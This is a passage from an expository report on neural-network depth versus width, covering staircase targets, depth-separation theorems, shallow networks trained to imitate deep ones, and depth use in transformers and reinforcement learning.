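Training can also fail when the subset is known but the features are not. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each example consisted of k small images of a straight line, and the label was the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines. A network that received only this label learned more slowly as k grew, and for large enough k it made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. When training also used the slope of each line as a label, the same architecture learned much faster, in runs of 2,500 steps. This supports the conjecture of Danhofer and colleagues that intermediate results make compositional targets easier to learn.

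### Staircases

The target itself can sometimes supply the intermediate results. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied targets such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

again with inputs of 1 and −1. The average product of this target with x₁ is 1, so the gradient carries information from the start, and a first unit can learn to output x₁. That leaves x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. No single input is correlated with this remainder, but the product of x₂ and the first unit's output is. A later unit that receives both can therefore find x₁x₂. Another unit can then combine x₁x₂ with x₃ to get the last term. A unit that squares its weighted sum can do the multiplication, since x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − 1.

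There are about 30 million ways to choose the ten inputs in a single product from thirty. A staircase that leads up to the same product adds one input at a time, so each step has at most thirty choices. Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer ReLU network, of width 40, on both targets. It learned the staircase to almost zero error but did no better on the single product than a trivial predictor. Measurements during training showed that the network learned the staircase's terms in order from shortest to longest.

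Their theorem covers any sum of s products of the inputs, as long as each product of two or more inputs can be made by multiplying another product in the sum by one more input. If the coefficients are neither too large nor too small, a deep network can learn the sum, and the time and number of examples it needs grow polynomially with the number of inputs and s.

The training method in the proof is far from standard. It trains a sparse random network with quadratic activations one unit at a time, starting with the lowest layer. It also adds noise to the weights and sets small ones to zero. Based on their experiments, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary gradient descent on ReLU networks also works.

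One hidden layer can represent these targets. The parity construction above uses 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 threshold units for the products in a ten-step staircase. Depth helps the proof because later layers can reuse products that earlier layers have learned. In 2022 Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Theodor Misiakiewicz showed that stochastic gradient descent can also train a network with one hidden layer on most staircase-like targets that involve a fixed number of inputs.

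### Does deep learning need a shallow approximation?

In a staircase function, learning the easy terms helps training reach the hard ones. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, argued more generally that gradient descent can train a deep network on a target only if a shallow network can already partly approximate it.

One test case is based on the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2ⁿ pieces remain. Points in these pieces are labelled 1 and points in the gaps are labelled −1, with half of the examples in each class. A deep network can fold the pieces on top of each other, as with the sawtooth, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units in n to classify every point correctly.

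How well a shallow network can do depends on which gaps the −1 examples come from. If they are spread evenly over the gaps from five rounds, a network that recognizes only the largest gap classifies 60% of the examples correctly, and recognizing the gaps from each further round adds 10 percentage points. If they all come from the smallest gaps, recognizing the larger gaps is no better than guessing.

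Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient descent fails in the second case. The pieces left after n rounds have total length (2/3)ⁿ, so when n is large, the kinks of a randomly initialized network will probably miss all of them. The network is then a straight line on each piece. Since both labels are arranged symmetrically within a piece, their contributions to the gradient cancel. For example, with 38 rounds, a network with 76 hidden layers of width 10 can classify every example correctly, but by their theorem the average gradient at the start is exactly zero with probability at least 99%.

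They also trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds and 50,000 examples. When the −1 examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks performed better, and wide enough ones had almost no error. Performance fell sharply as more of the −1 examples came from small gaps. With wide networks, this effect was absent for the Sierpinski triangle. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz concluded that depth separations that ignore training "should be taken with a grain of salt".

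Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved a more general version. They consider a sequence of targets that get harder as a parameter n grows. A class of networks weakly approximates the targets if its best loss is lower than that of a constant zero by at least 1/p(n), for some polynomial p. Their theorem says roughly this:

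If networks with two hidden layers cannot weakly approximate the targets, even when their width grows faster than any polynomial in n, then gradient descent with polynomially many steps makes almost no progress on those targets, however deep the trained network is.

The proof again uses the functions gⱼ. Near ordinary random initial weights, they are not steep, so a network with two hidden layers can approximate them. If the target were noticeably correlated with some gⱼ, such a network could weakly approximate the target, which contradicts the assumption. All the correlations must therefore be tiny, so the weights barely move, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

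The theorem assumes exact gradients, smooth activation functions and inputs spread evenly over a cube of fixed dimension. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent on single examples. Abbe and Sandon had already shown that this method can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it starts from suitable weights.

Under the theorem's assumptions, gradient descent does not learn Telgarsky's sawtooth when its values are rounded to labels of 1 and −1, even in a network deep enough to compute those labels. This is because networks with polynomial width and up to about √n layers can beat guessing on 2ⁿ alternating stretches by only an exponentially small margin.

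Weak approximation is necessary for learning but not sufficient, since one hidden layer can compute every parity exactly and gradient-based training can still fail to learn it. Malach and colleagues found a necessary and sufficient condition for whole classes of targets, using statistical-query algorithms, which rely only on averages over the examples, each known to limited precision. Such an algorithm can efficiently do better than guessing on every target in a class if and only if some fixed set of polynomially many features can weakly approximate every target in the class. Parities fail this condition because they are perpendicular to one another and there are too many of them for any such set to weakly approximate them all.

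Malach and colleagues concluded that essentially no target function is both efficiently learnable and "truly deep", where a truly deep function is one that shallow networks cannot even weakly approximate. They noted that one hidden layer appears to be enough to weakly approximate the targets of Eldan and Shamir and of Daniely, so the theorem leaves open whether deeper networks can learn them.

### Separations between one and two hidden layers

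Training can still favor deeper networks on a target that shallow networks can approximate roughly but not closely. Itay Safran and Jason Lee gave the first proof of this kind in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*. Their target is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. Under suitable distributions, a network with one hidden layer cannot efficiently reduce the error below the order of d⁻⁴, where d is the input dimension. Gradient descent can efficiently reach a lower error if the output unit also applies an activation function, which makes it a second hidden layer with one unit.

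Yunwei Ren, Mo Zhou and Rong Ge obtained a similar result for the cone max(0, 1 − |x|) in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (2023). They showed that training can find a good network with two hidden layers for this function. Safran, Eldan and Shamir had already proved that a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units to approximate it to within a small enough error.

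The target of Nichani, Damian and Lee, a function of a quadratic feature, has an explicit lower bound. According to *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), one hidden layer with a mean-square error of ε needs a width or a largest weight of at least about

(dε)^(c/√ε), for some constant c.

For fixed ε this is only a fixed power of d, but it grows faster than any polynomial if the required error shrinks as d grows. The approximation bounds for the ball and the cone also concern errors that shrink with d.

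### A target for logarithmic depth

In July 2026 a separation appeared that goes beyond two hidden layers and holds at a constant error. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, used a target that they call a deep quadratic function. For eight inputs of 1 or −1, it is

f(x) = (1/√3) [ ½ (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2) (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ].

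The function has three levels. Each product on the second and third levels multiplies two products from the level below. The coefficients are set so that each level contributes a third of the function's mean square, which is 1. In general, a function of this kind with d inputs, where d is a power of two, has log₂ d levels and d − 1 products. Other members of the family pair the inputs and products differently, and the learner is not given the pairing.

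Training starts with the pairs, because the target is correlated with each of them. The first layer forms all products of up to two inputs. Coordinate descent adjusts the weight of each product while keeping the others fixed, and sets it to zero if it stays small. The remaining products go to the next layer together with the original inputs. That layer can find the products of four inputs by testing products of two features, and the following layer finds the product of eight. The same product can arise in several ways, but once one copy has the right weight, nothing remains for the others to fit.

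This process satisfies three conditions that Ren, Dandi and colleagues had proposed for successful layer-by-layer training. The target must correlate with its lower-level parts, the lower layers must not overfit the higher-level parts, and training must make the lower-level features identifiable.

Ren, Wang and Lee proved that a network with log₂ d + 1 layers learns every function in the family from polynomially many examples in polynomial time. For a fixed error, their guarantee requires on the order of d¹⁰ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 10²⁰ for a hundred inputs. The number actually needed may be much smaller.

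Their lower bound covers networks with any fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial width, smooth activation functions such as the logistic function, and controlled weights. When d is large enough, every such network has a root-mean-square error of at least ¼ on these targets. The proof replaces each activation function with a polynomial and shows that the network is close to a polynomial of degree below √d. Such a polynomial cannot capture any part of a product of √d or more inputs. With 1,024 inputs, six of the ten levels consist of these products.

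The limit on the weights is essential, because without it one hidden layer can compute the eight-input function exactly with 24 threshold units. A product of m inputs takes m threshold units but only one cosine unit. If k of the m inputs are −1, their product is cos(πk), which the cosine unit can compute with input weights of π/2. A single hidden layer of d − 1 cosine units therefore computes the whole target for d inputs.

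The unit for the longest product then has a weight vector of length (π/2)√d, or about 50 for 1,024 inputs. The lower bound applies only to networks whose layers stretch their input by at most a very small power of d, which excludes this unit when d is large. A deep network can build the same product in stages, and Ren, Wang and Lee show that no layer then needs to stretch its input by more than a factor of 5. Depth therefore reduces the size of the weights here, not the number of units. Training could reach a length of 50, so the theorem does not rule out a shallow network learning the target with moderate weight growth.

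### Do the two results conflict?

Malach and colleagues proved that a deep network cannot learn certain targets because shallow ones cannot approximate them. Ren, Wang and Lee proved that a deep network can learn a target that shallow ones cannot approximate. The assumptions differ in several ways:

| | Malach and colleagues | Ren, Wang and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | fixed number, spread evenly over a cube | growing number, each 1 or −1 |
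| Limit on shallow networks | hardly better than a constant | error of at least ¼ |
| Training of the deep network | exact gradient descent | one weight at a time, layer by layer |
| Outcome for the deep network | almost no progress | success |

One hidden layer can learn to compute the pairs on the first level of a deep quadratic function with small weights. With d inputs, this reduces the mean-square error by 1/log₂ d, for example from 1 to 0.9 when d is 1,024. That is far more than weak approximation requires, so the results are compatible and the general conjecture of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz survives. A counterexample would have to be a target that a deep network learns even though shallow networks do hardly better than guessing. Such a target could not have an easy first level, which the training method of Ren, Wang and Lee needs as its starting point.

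## Shallow networks trained to imitate deep ones: the experiments

The proofs about training concern target functions that mathematicians designed. Nobody can write down the target function for speech, photographs or text, so researchers compare shallow and deep networks on these tasks by experiment. If the shallow network does worse, either no shallow network of that size can match the deep one or training failed to find one that does.

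In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Ba and Caruana found a way to tell these two explanations apart. They trained deep networks on labelled data, then trained a shallow network to reproduce the deep networks' outputs instead of the labels. If the shallow network succeeds with no more parameters than a deep one, the function does not require depth.

The imitator learned to match the scores that the deep networks give each label before converting them to probabilities. For example, the scores 10, 20 and 30 become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. Training on these probabilities would give most of the weight to the third label and very little to the other two, whereas training on the scores gives all three equal weight.

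### Speech

The first experiment used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech with 462 speakers for training and 24 others for the final test. Each input is a list of 1,845 numbers describing a short stretch of sound. The network chooses among 183 labels, three for each of 61 speech sounds. The error below is roughly the percentage of speech sounds that the system gets wrong.

| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Error |
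|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 units | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Convolutional layer and three more hidden layers | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks, averaged | labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | outputs of the nine | 12 million | 21.6% |
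| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | outputs of the nine | 180 million | 20.0% |

The small imitator did slightly better than the network with three hidden layers and about as many parameters. The large one came close to a single convolutional network, though with fourteen times as many parameters. Both imitators also have a layer of 250 units without an activation function, which speeds up training. This layer does not make them deeper, because its weights can be multiplied into those of the hidden layer.

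The comparison at 12 million parameters is slightly uneven because the imitator learned from nine convolutional networks, while the deep network learned only from labels, so a deep imitator might have done better still. But the result shows that a network with one hidden layer can match the performance of a network with three that was trained in the ordinary way.

### Why imitation helps

The two networks with 400,000 units were trained on the same 1.1 million inputs, but changing the targets (and dropping a precaution against overfitting) reduced the error from 23.6% to 20.0%. The network trained on labels was therefore large enough to do better, but its training didn't find the better weights.

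Ba and Caruana suggest several reasons why a deep network's outputs are easier to learn from than the original labels. A label gives only one of the 183 possibilities, while the deep network's scores also show which others were plausible. If a few labels are wrong, the deep network may not reproduce the mistakes. Its outputs also depend only on the input, whereas a label can depend on information that the input doesn't contain. The shallow networks trained on labels soon began to overfit, while those trained to imitate the deep network tended not to.

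Imitation also makes unlabelled inputs useful, since the deep network can supply a target for any of them. This reduces the imitator's sample complexity problem, although someone still has to train the deep network first. TIMIT had no further recordings of the same kind, and Ba and Caruana think this is why the imitators never matched the nine networks they learned from. The imitators kept improving when the networks they imitated improved, and Ba and Caruana saw little evidence that the shallow networks were running out of capacity.

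### Small photographs

The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Ba and Caruana added a million unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones. The teacher was an average of four convolutional networks, which misclassified 11.0% of the test images. The imitator misclassified 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for the same design trained on labels.

By this report's count, this imitator had two hidden layers rather than one. Ba and Caruana put a convolutional layer in front of the 30,000 ordinary hidden units because early trials had shown that networks without convolution do badly on these images at any depth.

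The imitator was also much larger than the deep networks, with about 70 million parameters. Ba and Caruana's figure of about 35,000 parameters for one of the four deep networks must be wrong, because that network has three convolutional layers of 128 filters each. Even with 3 × 3 filters, connecting two of those layers takes 128 × 128 × 9, or 147,456, weights. A later paper gives 2.1 million parameters for the network, which makes the imitator about 33 times as large.

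### A more careful test on the same images

In that later paper, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues repeated the image experiment with a better teacher and strict limits on size. To build the teacher, they trained 129 deep networks with eight convolutional layers and averaged the outputs of sixteen, reaching 93.8% accuracy. They then trained shallow and deep networks to imitate this teacher on the same altered copies of the training images.

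A failed imitation is informative only if the training was good. Urban and colleagues therefore used an automatic search to choose the learning rate, the initial weights, the widths of the layers and other settings separately for each kind of imitator. The best accuracies were:

| Imitator | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
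| Two hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Five hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The convolutional imitators also had one ordinary hidden layer. Even the largest imitator with one convolutional layer was slightly less accurate than the smallest with two, which had about a thirtieth as many parameters. Without convolution, a second hidden layer helped but a fourth and fifth did not. This agrees with what Poggio and colleagues found on the same images.

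Imitation again helped the shallower networks most. At 10 million parameters, it raised the accuracy of a network with one convolutional layer from 84.6% to 87.3%, and that of a network with four from 91.75% to 92.6%. The best network with a single hidden layer reached 70.2%, up from about 64% in earlier work but still more than 20 percentage points below the network with four convolutional layers.

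Part of that gap arises because comparing networks with equal numbers of parameters favours convolution, whatever the depth. An ordinary hidden layer can reproduce the output of 100 convolutional filters on a 32-by-32 image, but it needs about 100,000 units with 3,072 input weights each, or more than 300 million weights. A convolutional layer needs only a few thousand because it applies the same weights at every position.

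This doesn't explain the differences among the convolutional imitators. Those differences suggest that several layers help on this task at these sizes, but unlike Telgarsky's lower bound, they don't rule out a better shallow network. Urban and colleagues left open why the extra layers are necessary.

### The one-hidden-layer networks inside a transformer

More recent comparisons mostly concern the transformers behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each of its layers has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feedforward block then processes each token's list separately. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, write the feedforward block as

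FFN(x) = W₂ F(W₁x).

W₁x is a list of weighted sums of the inputs, F applies the activation function to each of them, and W₂ forms weighted sums of the results. This is a one-hidden-layer network with many outputs instead of one and no biases. A transformer with 80 layers therefore contains 80 one-hidden-layer networks in a row, with attention between them.

The designer of a transformer has to choose how many such layers to use and how wide to make them, where width is the length of each token's list of numbers. According to *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026), a transformer with D layers of width W has about 12DW² parameters, not counting those tied to its vocabulary. The largest Llama 3 model the paper discusses has 80 layers of width 8,192, so a single layer with as many parameters would have a width of about 73,000.

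### Depth against width at equal size

By the same formula, a transformer with four times as many layers must be half as wide to have the same number of parameters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two such language models, each with 1.01 billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary. One had 36 layers, the other had 9 wider ones, and both needed the same amount of arithmetic. The deeper model was consistently better. The experiment does not show at what depth the advantage ends.

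*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 shapes of much smaller language models at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew roughly as the 0.46th power of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters should have about 2.9 times as many layers and be 1.9 times as wide. However, changing the shape also changed the number of attention units and the relative size of the feedforward block, so the study does not isolate the effect of depth.

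Fahim and Karim studied 30 language models and reached a different conclusion. At about 7 billion parameters, a model with 32 layers had a loss of 2.298, while a narrower one with 64 layers had a loss of 2.417. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Their fitted formulas imply that a model with ten times as many parameters should have only 1.4 times as many layers.

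Fahim and Karim's evidence is weak. They trained each model once, with the same peak learning rate for every shape, and they give the size of the 64-layer model as 6.38 billion parameters in one place and 7.08 billion in another. The learning rate can matter a good deal. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gave a model with a billion parameters a lasting advantage. Fahim and Karim's smaller models also only partly support their claim that loss rises beyond a critical depth. At width 512, the loss rose from 3.435 with 16 layers to 3.468 with 24, then fell to 3.441 with 32.

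### Do language models use all their layers?

Deeper language models generally perform better, but their later layers may not build on the earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed school mathematics problems, usually ten, and measured how much the outputs of the later layers changed.

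Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens. The second half still mattered for the current prediction because it seemed to refine the next token's probabilities.

If the model solved problems step by step through its layers, harder problems should use more of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with questions that require combining several facts in sequence and with mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, using 20 examples per level. They found no sign that harder problems used later layers. They also used linear formulas to predict the values computed in the layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth, such as those halfway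 up each model, matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar processing over more layers.

These results describe particular trained models, not what transformers can do. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics alone, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. Language models can also carry out a long calculation by writing down intermediate steps, because they run all their layers again for every token.

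Sun, Song and colleagues found a similar pattern by deleting single layers from three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, without retraining. Deleting a layer beyond about the eighteenth usually had little effect on the score on a broad test of knowledge, while deleting an early one could lower it severely. They blame a common design called pre-layer normalization, in which each layer works on a rescaled copy of a running total, then adds its output to the total itself, which is not rescaled. If every layer adds an independent contribution of length 1, the total after 64 layers has a length of about 8, so the next layer changes it by only about an eighth.

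To test this explanation, they trained two small models that differed only in where they applied normalization. The deep layers were the important ones in the model that normalized after each block instead of before it. They also proposed dividing the normalized input of layer l by √l, which reduced the loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

Later work confirms the pattern but gives less support to the remedy of dividing by √l. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found unused depth in models of different sizes, including ones trained to reason. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that the layers of deeper models were less effective. In the experiments of *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), dividing by √l did not make models use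 their later layers more, but starting with few layers and adding others during training did.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) reports tests with up to 512 layers in which every design used its own best learning rate at each depth. Transformers with pre-layer normalization stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, and those with the √l correction got worse beyond 96. A new design that widens the running total had the lowest loss at every depth. So the depth at which further layers stop helping depends on the design as well as the task.

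According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to their depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. Barron's theorem gives the same rate for adding units to a single hidden layer, whereas the error of Yarotsky's folding network falls exponentially with depth. If this explanation is right, much of the benefit that language models get from depth resembles the benefit of adding width.

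### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

Depth has made a larger difference in some experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Networks for controlling simulated robots usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones to reach given goals, without demonstrations or hints along the way. One network, the actor, chooses the movements, and another, the critic, learns to judge whether a movement leads towards the goal.

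The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal. Going from 4 hidden layers to 64 raised it from 13 to 649 for a humanoid robot, from 61 to 441 for a four-legged robot in a large maze, and from 308 to 762 for an arm pushing an object. Performance often improved abruptly as layers were added. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze where a wall blocked the way, a network with 256 layers learned to vault over it.

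Adding width helped less than adding depth. In three tasks, 8 layers of 256 units did better than 4 layers of any width up to 2,048. The widest network had about 35 million parameters, while even 32 layers of 256 units have only about 2 million.

Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks do better only because they explore more and so collect better data. They let one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. The benefit of depth therefore came from both exploration and learning.

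The benefit of depth also depended on the training method. Three standard methods gained nothing from more than four layers. When the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded data instead of its own attempts, performance fell sharply with depth in two of three tasks. ReLU units performed worse than a smooth alternative. Training became unstable at 1,024 layers, so only the critic was that deep and the actor had 512 layers. None of the networks had a single hidden layer, so the experiments compare deep networks with moderately shallow ones.

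### Parallel width and sequential depth

Two networks of equal size can take very different amounts of time to train. A graphics processor can compute the units in one layer simultaneously because they do not depend on each other, but it has to compute the layers in order. Ba and Caruana's deep networks usually took 8 to 12 hours to train, while shallow imitators of similar accuracy took one or two hours, although some had more parameters. For the humanoid robot, going from 4 layers to 64 increased the training time from 1.5 hours to 11.

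*Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with about 100,000 parameters, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. On small graph tasks, all of them, including the one-layer model with its single feedforward block, reached similar losses and accuracies, but the shallow ones trained and ran much faster.

For large language models, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that the shortest possible time per token is proportional to the number of layers times the ⅔ power of the width. By this rule, a model with 36 layers needs at least 2.5 times as long per token as one with 9 layers and twice the width. Measurements in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) also show the time rising linearly with the number of layers. Training the deeper model takes more memory too, because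 the results stored for each token grow with depth times width, which doubles in this example.

The deeper network's speed disadvantage shrinks when the processor works on more problems at once. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a network with 24 layers of width 256 needed about half as much arithmetic as one with 12 layers of width 512. The deeper network was still slower with small batches, at 4.4 minutes against 4.0, but it was faster with larger ones, at 2.8 minutes against 3.3.

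The most accurate design for a given number of parameters may therefore not be the most accurate for a given time limit. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) found that deeper small language models were generally more accurate than shallower ones of the same size, though the gains gradually diminished. But when the models had three seconds to respond, the most accurate of those tested had 12 layers. The best ratio of depth to width generally rose as the time limit increased.
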